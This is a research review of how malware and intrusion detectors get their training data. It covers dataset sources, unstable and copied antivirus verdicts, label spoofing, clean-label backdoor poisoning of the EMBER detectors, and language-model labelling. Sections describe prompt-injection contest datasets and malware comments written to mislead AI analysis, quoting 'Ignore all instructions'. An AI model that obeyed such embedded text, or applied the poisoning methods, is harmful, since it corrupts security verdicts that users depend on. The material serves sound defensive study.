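Even a company with access to everyone's files would have few examples of a new attack. Joyce and colleagues found 6,787 malware families in the EMBER2024 dataset. Twelve of them accounted for 34% of the malicious files, while 3,124 had five files or fewer.

Malware that evades detection is scarcer still. The same researchers looked for files that no engine flagged at first, but that enough of them flagged at least 30 days later to count as malicious. In 64 weeks they found 6,315, including 256 Android apps. When they ran their detector on these files mixed with the ordinary benign test files, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.57, compared with more than 0.99 on the normal test set. As with new families, the class ratio explains part of the drop, but the detector clearly has trouble with malware that the engines also missed at first.

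Sometimes a vendor already has the example it needs and doesn't know it. Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues cite earlier research on malware from long-running, targeted attacks. Most of those samples had gone unnoticed in shared collections for months or years before anyone discovered the attacks, because no analyst had looked at them closely.

### Where vendors get their data

A vendor can collect files that its customers send through its products. It can join a paid exchange, in which companies swap files by agreement or sell them by subscription. It can buy access to a multi-scanner platform such as VirusTotal, or download one of the fixed datasets that researchers publish. It can also use free community feeds such as VirusShare, a very large malware archive, and MalwareBazaar, where users share recent malware.

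| Source | Size | Age of files | Who can add files | Who assigns labels | Is there a fixed version to check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own customer data | Rarely published; grows with the number of customers | Current | Customers, and anyone who attacks them | The vendor | Only if the vendor saves dated copies |
| Paid exchanges | Rarely published | Mostly recent | Member companies, which may pass on files from elsewhere | The sender or, often, the recipient | Only if the recipient saves dated copies |
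| Multi-scanner platforms | 235 million files in one year at VirusTotal | Minutes to many years | Anyone | Antivirus engines; the buyer combines their verdicts | No; verdicts change and files can disappear |
| Open research datasets | About 130,000 to 20 million files | Newest files about two to nine years old | The creators, often using files the public uploaded | The creators, usually from engine verdicts | Yes |
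| Community feeds | More than 41 million files at VirusShare | Recent and old | Contributors and the site's operators | Nobody at VirusShare; contributors and automatic rules at MalwareBazaar | Partly; some publish numbered or monthly archives |

Purchased files do not always come with labels. The feed that partner companies supplied for *Unveiling Zeus* had no antivirus names, so the researchers had to search it with their own detection rules. Recipients also seldom learn how a file was found. Companies and users who submit files to VirusTotal, for example, do not specify where they got them.

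Free data also takes work to collect and label. When the RawMal-TF team collected its files, VirusShare offered 487 archives totalling nearly 17 terabytes, with no labels. VirusTotal's free service allowed too few requests to label them in a reasonable time, and MalwareBazaar's download interface was unreliable. The team instead used labels that other researchers had computed for VirusShare, and got copies of MalwareBazaar files from another archive, VX Underground, where the filename often included the family name.

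These sources overlap a great deal. In the 2015 study, 90% of the files the company received were also on VirusTotal, and so is every file in EMBER2024. A vendor that combines a paid exchange, a multi-scanner platform and an open dataset may therefore be getting the same files three times, with labels from the same engines, so agreement among the three is weak evidence that a label is right. An attacker who uploads a file to VirusTotal may get it into all three sources.

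### The main public malware datasets

Before the EMBER dataset, researchers who wanted to train a malware detector had to use company data or a few thousand files of their own. The security company Endgame supported the 2018 release of EMBER, which contains features from about a million Windows files collected up to 2017. A second version covers files collected up to 2018, chosen to be harder to classify, and gives malware family names derived automatically from antivirus engine verdicts. Neither version includes the original files, and both are too old to represent current malware.

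SOREL-20M (2020) is about twenty times as large. It was the first large labelled dataset to include the malware itself, disarmed by overwriting two fields in each file's header so that Windows would not run it. It doesn't include the original goodware files. SOREL-20M tags malware with 11 kinds of behaviour but doesn't name families, so Mocko and colleagues could not use it to study them. By the time EMBER2024 came out in 2025, SOREL-20M's files were about six years old, and no newer dataset of more than a million files had both malware and goodware.

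BODMAS (2021) is much smaller, with 134,435 files, but better documented in some respects. Each file has a date, so researchers can use the dataset to study drift. Its malware family labels come from custom scripts, and experts labelled some files by hand. The release includes the malware itself. BODMAS uses the same features as EMBER, so a detector built for one dataset can run on the other. Its main drawback is size, since every two weeks of EMBER2024 contain almost as much malware as all of BODMAS.

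EMBER2024 is more recent, with 3.2 million files from September 2023 to December 2024. It covers six formats, including Android apps, Linux programs and PDF documents, while the other three datasets cover only Windows. Files are labelled as malicious or benign, and malware can also be labelled by family, behaviour, the weaknesses it exploits and the group behind it, although few files have the last two labels. Weekly quotas make drift easier to measure, and the 6,315 initially undetected files form a separate "challenge" set.

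The dataset does not include the original files, and half of the files represented in its training and test sets are malicious, a far larger share than on customers' computers. Its labelling rules also exclude files that only a few antivirus engines flagged, which are probably among the hardest to classify. As of October 2026, the newest file is nearly two years old. The published code may be more useful than the data, because a vendor with VirusTotal access can use it to collect a current set by the same method.

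Some larger and more recent collections contain only malware. VirusShare had more than 41 million files when Joyce and colleagues counted, and MalDICT, a research dataset, has 5.5 million. A vendor can use them to fill gaps in its malicious class, but not to measure false alarms. If the vendor combines them with goodware from elsewhere, it runs into the problem Chow and colleagues demonstrated with app markets, where the detector learned to recognise the source.

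### Labelling errors in network-intrusion datasets

Network traffic is even harder to share than files, because it contains what people read and write. Researchers often stage attacks on a laboratory network and publish the recorded traffic. They can label this traffic easily because they know which machine attacked which target and when.

CICIDS2017, from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, is one of the best-known datasets of this kind. It contains five days of network traffic recorded in July 2017, while programs imitated ordinary users and the researchers ran attacks on a schedule. A program grouped the packets into flows, each representing a connection between two machines, and the researchers used the schedule to label the flows.

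For *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (2021), Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen re-examined the recorded packets and found errors at several stages. The grouping program treated some connections as finished too early, so the last few packets formed a separate flow. That flow received the attack label even though it contained only the connection's closing messages. Other flows came from attacks that failed before sending anything harmful. The researchers rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the original data.

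Errors like these do more damage than random ones because a detector can learn their pattern. A detector trained on the original labels might treat leftover closing packets as a sign of an attack. It would score well on test data with the same fault but raise false alarms on a real network.

Tavallaee and colleagues reported in 2009 that about 78% of the training records and 75% of the test records in an older dataset, KDD Cup 1999, were duplicates. Researchers had been using the dataset for a decade by then.

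### Prompt-injection attempts from games and contests

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker writes text that makes the model ignore its developer's instructions and follow the attacker's. When companies began to sell such software, they had few recorded attacks to learn from. Several research groups collected more examples by inviting the public to attack a model.

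Toyer and colleagues collected attack data through an online game, described in *Tensor Trust* (2023). Each player protects an account by writing instructions that tell a language model to grant access only to someone who enters a secret code. Other players try to get in without the code or make the model reveal it. The game checks whether the model's answer grants access and records the result. It produced more than 126,000 attacks and 46,000 sets of defensive instructions.

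Schulhoff and colleagues ran the HackAPrompt contest in 2023. Entrants had to make a model produce a particular phrase despite instructions that became harder to overcome, and the contest collected over 600,000 prompts aimed at three models. In a later contest, LLMail-Inject, entrants wrote emails to a simulated assistant that read a user's mail. An attack succeeded if the assistant sent an email the user had not asked for. Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) report 208,095 different submissions from 839 participants.

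All three projects could label attacks automatically because a program could check whether each attempt succeeded. The label records whether a text worked against a particular model with particular instructions, not whether the text is malicious. A failed attempt may be a serious attack that the defence stopped, or a player typing something to see what happens. Anyone training a detector on the data has to decide how to label the failures and find ordinary, harmless messages elsewhere.

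### Shared resources and shared faults

Few developers have the resources to build everything themselves, so they reuse one another's work. Lohn (2021) argues in *Poison in the Well* that sharing datasets, trained models and code libraries has made machine learning both fast and vulnerable. Developers of image software, for example, usually start from ImageNet, a collection of 14 million hand-labelled pictures, so they need to add only the pictures specific to their product.

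If thousands of products depend on a few shared resources, an attacker who alters one may affect them all. Many people contribute to these resources, and the developers who use them rarely know who the contributors are. Small changes are also hard to detect. Lohn describes an experiment in which researchers caused a model to mistake planes for frogs by making barely visible changes to pictures of frogs, while leaving every label correct.

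Lohn's evidence of real attacks comes mainly from ordinary software. Event-Stream's tired author handed the library, which had two million downloads a week, over to a volunteer, who added code that stole Bitcoin. This shows that attackers exploit trust in shared projects, but the comparison with data isn't exact. A malicious library behaves much the same wherever it runs, while the effect of a planted sample depends on which features a vendor uses and what else is in its training set. Lohn acknowledges that it is hard to know how serious the risk is.

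There is still a strong case for sharing data. Researchers can compare detectors properly only if they test them on the same files. Joyce and colleagues report that over 600 papers from more than 350 institutions have cited the original EMBER. In a sample of those papers, 36% were about defending machine-learning systems for security and 18% were about attacking them. Severi and colleagues used EMBER for their poisoning experiments, so some of what vendors know about poisoning comes from open data. Open data also lets outsiders find errors, as Engelen and colleagues did with CICIDS2017. Only the owner can check a private dataset, which may contain just as many errors.

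Small defenders benefit most from public datasets. A large vendor can manage without public data, but a start-up or a university security team may have little else. Attackers can also use the data, for example to train a stand-in for a detector they want to evade, as Dolejš and colleagues did in their experiments. Keeping datasets private would make that harder, but it would also deprive the defenders who have the fewest alternatives.

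Much of the disagreement goes away if we separate who can read a dataset from who can change it. Anyone can read EMBER2024, but only its creators can change it, so an attacker could only have added files while they were collecting it. A feed that accepts public uploads gives attackers another chance every day. Lohn doesn't recommend that developers stop sharing. One proposal is a repository of security-checked data, models and code, with fingerprints so that users can confirm they have the same version. This would help with fixed datasets, but a vendor that needs this week's malware would still have to take files that nobody has had time to check.

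## Labels taken from antivirus engines

Analysts can't check every file, so most training labels come from a rule that combines the verdicts of many antivirus engines. These verdicts are weaker evidence than you would expect from their number, because they change from day to day and many engines share technology or repeat one another's results.

### Thresholds and weights

Researchers usually label a file malicious if the number of engines that flag it reaches a threshold, *t*. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 115 academic papers that used VirusTotal. Of these, 50 used a threshold of one engine, 24 used a higher number, and eight used a percentage of the engines. Ten relied on a hand-picked group of trusted engines, but researchers disagreed about which engines to trust. One paper's group had five engines,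 only two of which were in another paper's group.

Simple arithmetic shows why one flag is too few. Suppose each of 65 engines wrongly flags 1% of harmless files, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them flags a given harmless file is

*1 − 0.99^65 ≈ 48%*

The chance that five or more do so is about 0.05%. But a higher threshold also excludes malware that only a few engines recognise. *EMBER2024* required five flags, and the original EMBER required 40. *MH-1M* (2025), which describes a dataset of 1.34 million Android apps, also notes that requiring more engines makes the labels more trustworthy but significantly reduces recall.

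Zhu and colleagues also tested thresholds on files they knew to be malicious or harmless. They used obfuscation tools, which rewrite code so that it is hard to read, to make 120 new variants of four ransomware programs and 80 variants of two harmless programs. They also compiled or collected 156 ordinary harmless programs. Thresholds from 2 to 15 separated the ransomware well from the ordinary programs, but no threshold separated it well from the obfuscated harmless ones. To get 95% of the malware labels right, the researchers had to require 45 to 55 flags, which left out about half of the ransomware.

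About a quarter of the engines flagged more than 70% of the obfuscated harmless files, probably because they treated obfuscation itself as a sign of malware. This is a problem for real training sets, because software companies also obfuscate programs to prevent copying. Choosing well-known engines doesn't solve the problem, since Microsoft's and Symantec's were among those that seemed to make this mistake. The test was small, with only six original programs behind the 200 obfuscated files.

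A vendor can instead give some engines more weight than others. If engine *i* flags a share *rᵢ* of malware and a share *fᵢ* of goodware, and the engines are independent, each flag adds

*ln(rᵢ ÷ fᵢ)*

to the evidence that the file is malicious. An engine that doesn't flag the file adds ln((1 − *rᵢ*) ÷ (1 − *fᵢ*)), which is normally negative. A flag from an engine that catches 60% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of goodware is worth about 2.5. A flag from one that catches 90% but also flags 70% of goodware is worth only 0.25, although this engine catches more malware.

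These error rates aren't known in advance, so one common method, the Dawid–Skene algorithm, estimates them from the verdicts. It starts with the majority label for each file, measures how often each engine disagrees with it, recalculates the labels with the resulting weights, and repeats until the labels stop changing. *Maat* (2020) describes two earlier studies that also weighted engines, one of which used reports on about 280,000 files. Neither tested whether the new labels produced a better detector. Any method of this kind also has trouble when engines copy each other. If ten products repeat one engine's verdicts, they make up much of the majority, and all ten then look accurate.

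### How often verdicts change

For their main measurement, Zhu and colleagues picked 14,423 Windows programs first submitted to VirusTotal on 31 August 2018. About half were flagged by at least one engine that day. The researchers had VirusTotal rescan every file daily for 13 months and recorded the verdicts of 65 engines.

The engines changed their verdicts 2.57 million times. More than two-thirds of these changes were part of short-lived reversals, in which an engine switched its verdict and then switched back, usually the next day. Two-thirds of all changes coincided with an engine update. Another 15% occurred when neither the engine's version nor its update date had changed, and the researchers had no good explanation for these. A few engines caused much of the instability, and AegisLab alone accounted for 14% of the changes.

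Waiting did little to settle the individual verdicts. On day 50, only 9% of the files had reached a point after which no engine changed its verdict again during the study. Combining the verdicts helped much more, because changes in opposite directions often cancelled out:

| Flags required | Files whose combined label changed during the study |
|---|---|
| 1 | 41.6% |
| 2 | 3.1% |
| 2 to 31 | Less than 10% |
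| 40 | 30.2% |

Yet 104 of the 115 surveyed papers used verdicts collected only once. In the 50 papers that required only one flag to label a file malicious, many labels may have depended on the day the researchers collected the verdicts. The original EMBER dataset's threshold of 40 flags is also in the unstable range. But the dataset excluded files with a middling number of flags, so a file that dropped from 41 flags to 39 would have been left out rather than labeled benign.

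Accuracy is a better reason to wait than stability, because a stable label can still be wrong. In the tests on known ransomware, the engines were less accurate on the first day than at the end of the study. By then, three-quarters of them caught nearly all the variants made with one obfuscation tool, but only a quarter did so for the other. Rescanning after a month or more, as EMBER2024 did, therefore corrects some early misses, but until then the detector has no labels for the newest malware. Some of the later flags may also be copies of earlier ones, so a rise from five flags to 20 is not necessarily four times the evidence.

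### Family names

A vendor that wants to count its files from each malware family needs a family name for each file as well as a verdict. Antivirus companies use different names for the same family and mix them with other information, such as the file type. AVClass, the best-known tool for extracting family names, separates them from the other information, merges names it treats as equivalent, and chooses the most common one.

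*ClarAVy* (Joyce, Everett and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with an invented file that nine products flag. Two call it Andromeda, one Androm, two Gamarue and one Wauchos, all names for the same family. Two products give no family, and one wrongly calls it Zbot. A simple count gives a tie between Andromeda and Gamarue, but once the tool merges the four names, the count is six to one for the correct family.

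ClarAVy merges two differently spelled names if each appears in more than 1,000 reports and in more than 95% of the reports that contain the other. AVClass requires this kind of overlap in only one direction, so it is more likely to merge separate families. ClarAVy also ignores placeholders such as McAfee's "Artemis", counts related products as one vote, and estimates how often each product confuses one family with another. Joyce and colleagues used it to label about 40 million files. Its accuracy was 8 percentage points higher than the previous leading tool's on the MOTIF dataset and 12 points higher on the MalPedia collection.

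Better labeling software can't fully correct for inconsistent names from antivirus engines, and *An Analysis of Android Malware* warns that such names can cause AVClass and a similar tool, Euphony, to introduce errors silently. A more recent measurement, *Android Malware Family Labeling Perspectives from the Industry*, found that the tools' family labels also change over time. A vendor that labels January's files in January and June's in June may therefore see a new family appear, or an old one shrink, when only the names have changed. The vendor would do better to rerun the tool on fresh verdicts for all its files before deciding which families need more examples.

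### Why 20 engines may count as one

Suppose 20 antivirus engines flag a file, and each flags 60% of malware and 5% of harmless files. If the engines examined the file independently, the chance of all 20 flagging a harmless file would be 0.05^20, or about 1 in 10^26, so the malware label would almost certainly be correct.

Now suppose that 11 of the products use the same licensed engine, another six are a leading product and five that copy its verdicts, and the last three each do their own analysis. The 20 flags then come from five independent sources, and the chance that all five are wrong about a harmless file is 0.05^5, or 1 in 3.2 million. If all 20 verdicts come from a single source, the chance is 1 in 20.

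Each independent flag multiplies the odds that the file is malicious by 0.60 ÷ 0.05 = 12. If one file in ten in the feed is malicious, the odds start at 1 to 9:

| Source of the 20 flags | Independent sources | Chance of 20 flags on a harmless file | Chance that the flagged file is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every company did its own analysis | 20 | 1 in 10^26 | Practically 100% |
| Shared engine, copying and three separate analyses | 5 | 1 in 3.2 million | 99.996% |
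| All copied one verdict | 1 | 1 in 20 | 57% |

The calculation leaves out the engines that did not flag the file, and it treats copies as exact. For partial copying, the formula for near-duplicate files gives a rough guide. If the average correlation between the engines' verdicts is ρ, then 20 engines count as

*20 ÷ (1 + 19ρ)*

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5 that is 1.9, and no number of additional engines would bring it above two.

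Copying also makes thresholds less reliable. In the earlier example, a harmless file had a 1 in 2,000 chance of reaching five flags. If 11 of the 65 products repeat one engine's verdicts, a single mistake by that engine is enough for the file to reach the threshold, and the chance rises to at least 1 in 100.

*MalDICT* (2023) found 11 products in its data that used the BitDefender engine to varying degrees, often alongside their own technology. It also lists shared ownership and copying as reasons for similar verdicts, and says other causes are poorly understood.

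Zhu and colleagues found five groups of very similar engines, containing 16 engines in total. The largest group contained BitDefender, GData, Emsisoft and three others. On average, two engines in this group gave almost identical daily verdicts throughout the study for 98% of the files. Some of that agreement is expected, since about half the files had no flags at the start. But in one example, five of the six engines changed their verdicts on the same days. Under a looser definition of similarity, 28 of the 65 engines formed a single group.

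The researchers also looked at which engines changed their verdicts first. AegisLab, F-Secure, Comodo and Arcabit often switched to a verdict within a week of other engines. This doesn't prove copying, because companies that receive the same evidence may reach the same conclusion a few days apart. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) summarises an earlier study by Mohaisen and Alrawi, who suspected copying or sharing after finding that many engines followed a leading product. Kantchelian and colleagues found strongly correlated groups among about 80 engines, but no overall consensus.

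Vendors can count products with known business ties as one vote, as EMBER2024 does. This corrects for licensing and common ownership, but not for undisclosed copying.

### Copied mistakes and alleged sabotage

Kaspersky directly tested whether antivirus companies copied one another's verdicts. According to its own account, published in early 2010, its researchers created 20 harmless files, made the company's engine flag ten of them, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal. Within ten days, as many as 14 other companies were flagging the ten files. Kaspersky acknowledged that overcautious detection rules could explain some of the results, but presented the test as evidence that companies relied too heavily on one another.

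In August 2015, Reuters reported that two unnamed former Kaspersky employees had accused the company of secretly trying for years to make rival products flag harmless files, partly to punish companies that copied its work. They said its staff had altered copies of common legitimate software to look infected and submitted them anonymously to VirusTotal. The alleged targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast.

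Kaspersky denied ever running such a campaign, called such conduct unethical and dishonest, and said it had itself been a victim of altered files. Executives at the three rivals had previously told Reuters that someone was trying to cause false alarms, but they did not say it was Kaspersky. The evidence that altered files circulated is therefore much stronger than the evidence about who made them.

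*AI under Attack*, a 2019 Kaspersky paper by Chistyakov and Andreev, later described the same kind of attack as a danger to machine learning. They write that someone had poisoned VirusTotal's data with harmless files containing features of malware. If one engine wrongly flags such a file, other companies around the world may adopt the verdict and flag similar harmless files. The paper says that Kaspersky checks every labelled file from outside feeds against its own databases. That would limit copied mistakes if the databases are independent of the feeds, which outsiders can't easily confirm.

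MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a 2020 case involving VirusTotal. Researchers at McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. They traced it to many very similar files, which someone had generated from one original with a tool and uploaded within a short time. Some of the variants didn't run, but engines still assigned them to the ransomware family. A vendor that trained on these files would have learned from broken programs and overestimated how common the family was. The case shows that somebody could flood a shared platform with labelled files. It doesn't establish the uploader's motive or show that any detector became worse.

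### Label spoofing with Android apps

An inactive malicious file placed inside a harmless app can cause many antivirus engines to mislabel the app as malicious, even if the engines don't copy each other's labels. Lan and colleagues tested this kind of label spoofing with a method they call AndroVenom.

The researchers uploaded 160 apps containing an added malicious file to VirusTotal. Every app was flagged, on average by 13 of the 62 engines. They also uploaded 20,284 apps that they had unpacked and rebuilt without the malicious file, and no engine flagged any of them, so the added file caused the flags. AVClass assigned the spoofed apps to that file's malware family, which means an attacker can also choose the family name.

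An app flagged by 13 engines would be labelled malicious under most thresholds, probably including EMBER2024's, which requires five unrelated engines, but not under the original EMBER's, which requires 40. A vendor could raise its threshold to exclude these apps, but it would also lose recent malware that few engines recognise.

Lan and colleagues then measured the effect on detectors. To avoid polluting public data, they simulated the rest of the attack and changed the labels in their own dataset. It contained about 40,000 apps from September 2022 to April 2023, half of them malicious, and they used 80% for training. They extracted features in three ways: DREBIN, which uses permissions, function calls and network addresses; MaMaDroid, which uses sequences of function calls; and MalScan, which uses the network of functions that call one another. They trained five detectors and repeated each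 experiment with ten random splits of the data.

In the general attack, the researchers chose benign training apps at random and labelled them malicious. At a poisoning rate of 1%, they relabelled 328 apps. In the targeted attack, they tried to make detectors flag one harmless app, TikTok, by adding slightly different versions of it to the training data and labelling them malicious. Five versions made up about 0.015% of the training set.

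| Detector | Recall on clean data | Recall at 1% poisoning | Recall at 10% poisoning | Success against TikTok with 5 planted samples: 0.1% false positives | Same attack: 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN, linear model | 60.1% | 56.9% | 39.7% | 0% | 100% |
| DREBIN, boosted trees | 85.2% | 83.9% | 76.8% | 0% | 100% |
| DREBIN, neural network | 54.9% | 43.3% | 6.2% | 60% | 80% |
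| MaMaDroid, random forest | 60.0% | 56.4% | 50.1% | 90% | 100% |
| MalScan, random forest | 67.8% | 66.0% | 62.8% | 80% | 100% |

The three recall columns are for a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The paper's main result is a 15% drop in performance at a poisoning rate of 1% when false positives are kept low. In these detailed results, the drop ranges from 1.3 to 11.6 percentage points, so the 15% figure reflects the more vulnerable detectors better than the typical one. At a false-positive rate of 1%, no detector lost more than two points.

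Even the largest drop is uncertain, because the neural network's recall had a standard deviation of 13.5 points across splits. The test sets were probably too small for such a low false-positive rate. Each had about 4,150 harmless apps, so only four false alarms determined the threshold. The effect is much clearer at higher poisoning rates, though an attacker would need 3,287 spoofed apps in the training set to reach 10%.

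The targeted attack is more worrying because it needs few files and hardly affects overall recall. Its success depends heavily on the threshold. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, DREBIN's linear model never flagged TikTok, even with 1,000 planted samples, and the boosted trees needed 500 to flag it every time. The researchers tested only one target app and created its variants as sets of feature values, not as working apps, so their success against TikTok doesn't show that five files would be enough against any app.

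The attack depends on someone training a detector on labels from a shared platform. Lan and colleagues state that they don't assume antivirus companies retrain their main engines on VirusTotal submissions. A vendor that labels files through its own analysis would be much less exposed. Well-known apps also have a partial safeguard. Altering an app invalidates its developer's digital signature, so an antivirus company could keep a list of trusted signatures to avoid flagging the originals by mistake.

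### Malware labelled as benign

The opposite error happens when altered malware gets past the system that assigns the labels. To study this, Košťál and Jureček built a dataset of Windows malware altered with automatic tools, with 44,347 files sorted by family and 33,596 sorted by type, such as spyware. When a standard EMBER detector had caught the original file, the altered version evaded it 98% of the time in the family set and 92% in the type set.

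The researchers then imagined a company that labels new files with another detector and trains on the labelled files. Altered malware that fools the labelling detector enters the training set as goodware. They trained 99 detectors on each group, varying the amount of altered malware and the share of it that was mislabelled.

In the family group, poisoning at a rate of 0.5% raised evasion from 26.1% to 92.8% when every planted sample was mislabelled. The planted samples generally made the detector better at catching altered malware when at most 10% of them were mislabelled, but made it much worse when 20% or more were. The F1 score on ordinary test files was 0.996 with or without the 0.5% of mislabelled samples, so routine tests would not have revealed the damage.

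The same experiment had a less dramatic result on the second group, where 72.9% of the altered malware evaded the detector before any poisoning. Planted samples still helped when 20% were mislabelled. Košťál and Jureček suspect that the first group had too little variety. A detector trained on it caught only 27.5% of the malware in the second group, so the jump to 92.8% may partly reflect a weak detector that had memorised a few families.

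VirusTotal labels are also unlikely to be wrong for every altered file, because most of the leading antivirus products resisted the alterations fairly well. A vendor that labels a file benign only when no engine flags it would exclude many of these files from its benign data. The danger is greater for a company that labels its training data with one detector, especially if the same alterations fool both the old detector and the new one.

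### Can AI systems supply independent labels?

A language model can read a program's code and explain what it seems to do, which could give a vendor a second assessment that doesn't depend on antivirus verdicts. For instance, a model might detect that the malicious file in an AndroVenom app never runs. The assessment's independence would depend on the evidence given to the model.

In *MARS*, Choi (2026) tested six language models on 1,195 Windows and Linux programs. The models worked from extracts, without running the programs. These extracts included readable text, imported functions and matches with YARA rules, which are patterns analysts write to recognise malware. A model that gives weight to those matches can repeat the mistake of an antivirus engine that looks for the same pattern.

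Choi compared having a model label a program directly with having it list suspicious and harmless signs, which a fixed formula turned into a score. Direct labels were more accurate for all six models, by 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points. In a separate test with ten runs per file, the share of files that received the same verdict every time ranged from 36.7% to 93.1%, depending on the model and method. Not every change would turn malware into goodware, because the four possible verdicts included "suspicious" and "unknown". Still, a vendor that queries the model only once could rely on a verdict that might not be repeated, as could the researchers who read VirusTotal's verdicts on a single day.

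Asking the model to check its own answer doesn't solve this problem. In some of the tests, a second pass checked whether the evidence supported the model's claims. Choi warns that its mistakes may match those of the first pass, because the same kind of model processes much the same material. Models from different companies may also share mistakes if they were trained on the same public malware reports. At least some of Choi's tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a relatively small model from 2025, so stronger models may well be more accurate, but that wouldn't make their errors independent. If a test takes its correct answers from antivirus engines, a high score may only show that the model's answers match the engines' answers. A better test would use files whose nature the researchers already know, like the ones Zhu and colleagues made.

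Malware authors have already begun adding text to their malware to mislead AI analysis. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) reports on 84 such samples from four malware families, which Cisco's security research group, Talos, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest, FRUITSHELL, gives an attacker remote control of a computer, but its code includes a comment meant to convince AI tools that it only generates prime numbers. The comment has no effect when the program runs. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment in nine unrelated scripts by at least four authors or groups.

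The best of these techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of Fetterman's test runs. That is too unreliable for an attacker who needs one particular file to pass, but poisoning doesn't require every file to succeed. In Košťál and Jureček's family group, planted malware became harmful once 20% of it had the wrong label. The two percentages measure different things, and nobody seems to have tested the two together. A vendor that lets a language model assign labels with no other check would be taking an unnecessary risk.

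Defenders can search for the misleading text, because it has to be readable for the model. Fetterman advises building AI tools that treat any text inside a sample as evidence and never as an instruction. Choi told the models to do this in the prompts, but that doesn't guarantee that a model will comply.

For now, vendors should treat a language model's label as one more vote and measure its error rate on their own files. They should also save the model's findings, name and version. Choi kept the lists of signs from two models that their provider later withdrew, and could still calculate new verdicts from those lists after changing the scoring formula. A vendor that had saved only the final labels would have had to analyse every file again with a different model.

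## Planted samples in shared collections: experiments and real cases

A vendor can get every label right and still train a detector with a backdoor. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker plants harmless files that share a feature. Antivirus engines correctly label them harmless, and the detector learns to treat that feature as a sign that a file is safe. Researchers have made this work against detectors for Windows programs, PDF documents and Android apps. It works much less well when the attacker has to use real files instead of directly editing the numerical features computed from them, and there is little public evidence that criminals do it.

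### How true labels can mislead a detector

A clean-label backdoor works because the trigger appears in many benign training files and in few or no malicious ones. The formula for weighting antivirus engines gives an idea of how strong the effect can be. Suppose 6,000 of 300,000 benign training files contain the trigger and none of the 300,000 malicious files do. A simple detector might add one to each count, to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, and then weight the trigger as

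*ln(1 ÷ 6,001) ≈ −8.7*

The minus sign means the trigger is evidence of a harmless file. A flag from a fairly good engine was worth about 2.5, so the trigger would outweigh three such flags. LightGBM doesn't add up evidence this simply, but the outcome is similar. It builds its trees from yes-or-no questions that separate the two classes, and a question that picks out 6,000 benign files and no malware separates them very well.

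Real files that happen to contain the trigger can strengthen or weaken it. If *b* benign and *m* malicious files already have it and the attacker plants *k* more, the benign share of all training files with the trigger is

*(b + k) ÷ (b + k + m)*

For a combination that no real file has, this share is 100% however few files the attacker plants. If 3,000 malicious files and no benign ones already have the combination, 6,000 planted samples bring the share to only 67%. Attackers therefore benefit from unusual combinations, but defenders can more easily find thousands of files that share values found nowhere else. An attacker can instead choose values that many harmless programs already have, which hides the planted samples but usually makes the trigger weaker.

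### The backdoor experiments on EMBER

Severi and colleagues tried both approaches on the original EMBER dataset, which describes each Windows program by 2,351 features. They attacked two detectors trained on its 600,000 files: a LightGBM model with 100 decision trees and a four-layer neural network, which was slightly more accurate before the attack. They then added the trigger to malware that the clean detector had caught, and counted how much of it the poisoned detector still caught. Detection therefore starts at 100%, and any drop comes from the attack.

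They chose the trigger using SHAP, a method for explaining a model's verdicts. For each file, SHAP gives every feature a number that shows how far it pushed the score towards malicious or benign. Adding up these numbers over many files shows which features matter most and which values the detector associates with goodware.

The researchers combined the values in two ways. In the first, they picked each feature and its value separately, and after three or four features the combination no longer matched any real file. In the second, they picked only values that occur together in real harmless programs. Hundreds or thousands of genuine files then share the finished trigger, so the planted samples blend in.

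An attacker with full control needed few planted samples. With 1,500 planted samples (0.25% of the training set) and a trigger of eight features, LightGBM caught 31% of the marked malware. With 6,000 samples (1%), it caught less than 3%. Its accuracy on ordinary test files was 98.6%, the same as before the attack.

The attack was less effective against the neural network. With 1% planted samples and a trigger of 16 separately chosen features, the network detected 37% of the marked malware. A blended trigger of 32 features reduced that to 5%, and one of 128 features to less than 1%. Planting more files didn't always help the attacker. As the number increased from 3,000 to 12,000, the network's detection rate for malware with the 16-feature trigger rose from 21% to 54%, and it also rose for triggers of 32 and 64 features. The reason isn't clear, but an attacker who can't test the result could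 plant too many files as well as too few.

All these results assume that the attacker can write any value into the feature table. In a real program, an attacker can directly set only 35 of EMBER's features. The feature software condenses long lists, such as the text in a file, into a fixed number of counts, and it is extremely hard to work backwards from the counts to a file. Of the 35, the researchers kept the 17 that they could change without affecting other features.

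| What the attacker knows | Trigger | Planted samples | Marked malware that LightGBM still caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector and all training data | Any 8 features | 0.25% | 31% |
| The detector and all training data | Any 8 features | 1% | 3% |
| A stand-in model | Any 16 features, blended | 1% | About 18% |
| The detector and all training data | The 17 features | 1% | 56% |
| The detector's answers only | The 17 features | 1% | 45% |
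| The detector and all training data | The 17 features, blended | 1% | 83% |
| A stand-in model and a fifth of the data | The 17 features, blended | 1% | About 89% |
| A stand-in model and a fifth of the data | The 17 features, blended | 4% | About 60% |

When the attacker could use only the 17 features, LightGBM detected 56% of the marked malware instead of 3%. The attacker could make up for this by planting more samples, since the limited attack at a poisoning rate of 2% was about as strong as one with free choice of features at 1%.

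Knowing less about the detector weakened the attack surprisingly little. An attacker who used the 17 features and worked out the trigger on a stand-in model did about as well as one who had the detector itself, with 55% of marked malware still caught. Hiding the planted samples weakened the attack much more. For an attacker who knew everything, switching to a blended trigger raised detection of marked malware from 56% to 83%, while losing access to the detector and four-fifths of the data raised it by only another six points. However, none of the three defences that Severi and colleagues tried could isolate the samples planted with the blended trigger.

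The researchers describe the attacker who sees only the detector's answers as slightly weaker than one with full access, but in the table the weaker attacker does better (45% versus 56%, where lower is better for the attacker). Results may vary considerably between runs, so differences of about ten points shouldn't be given much weight.

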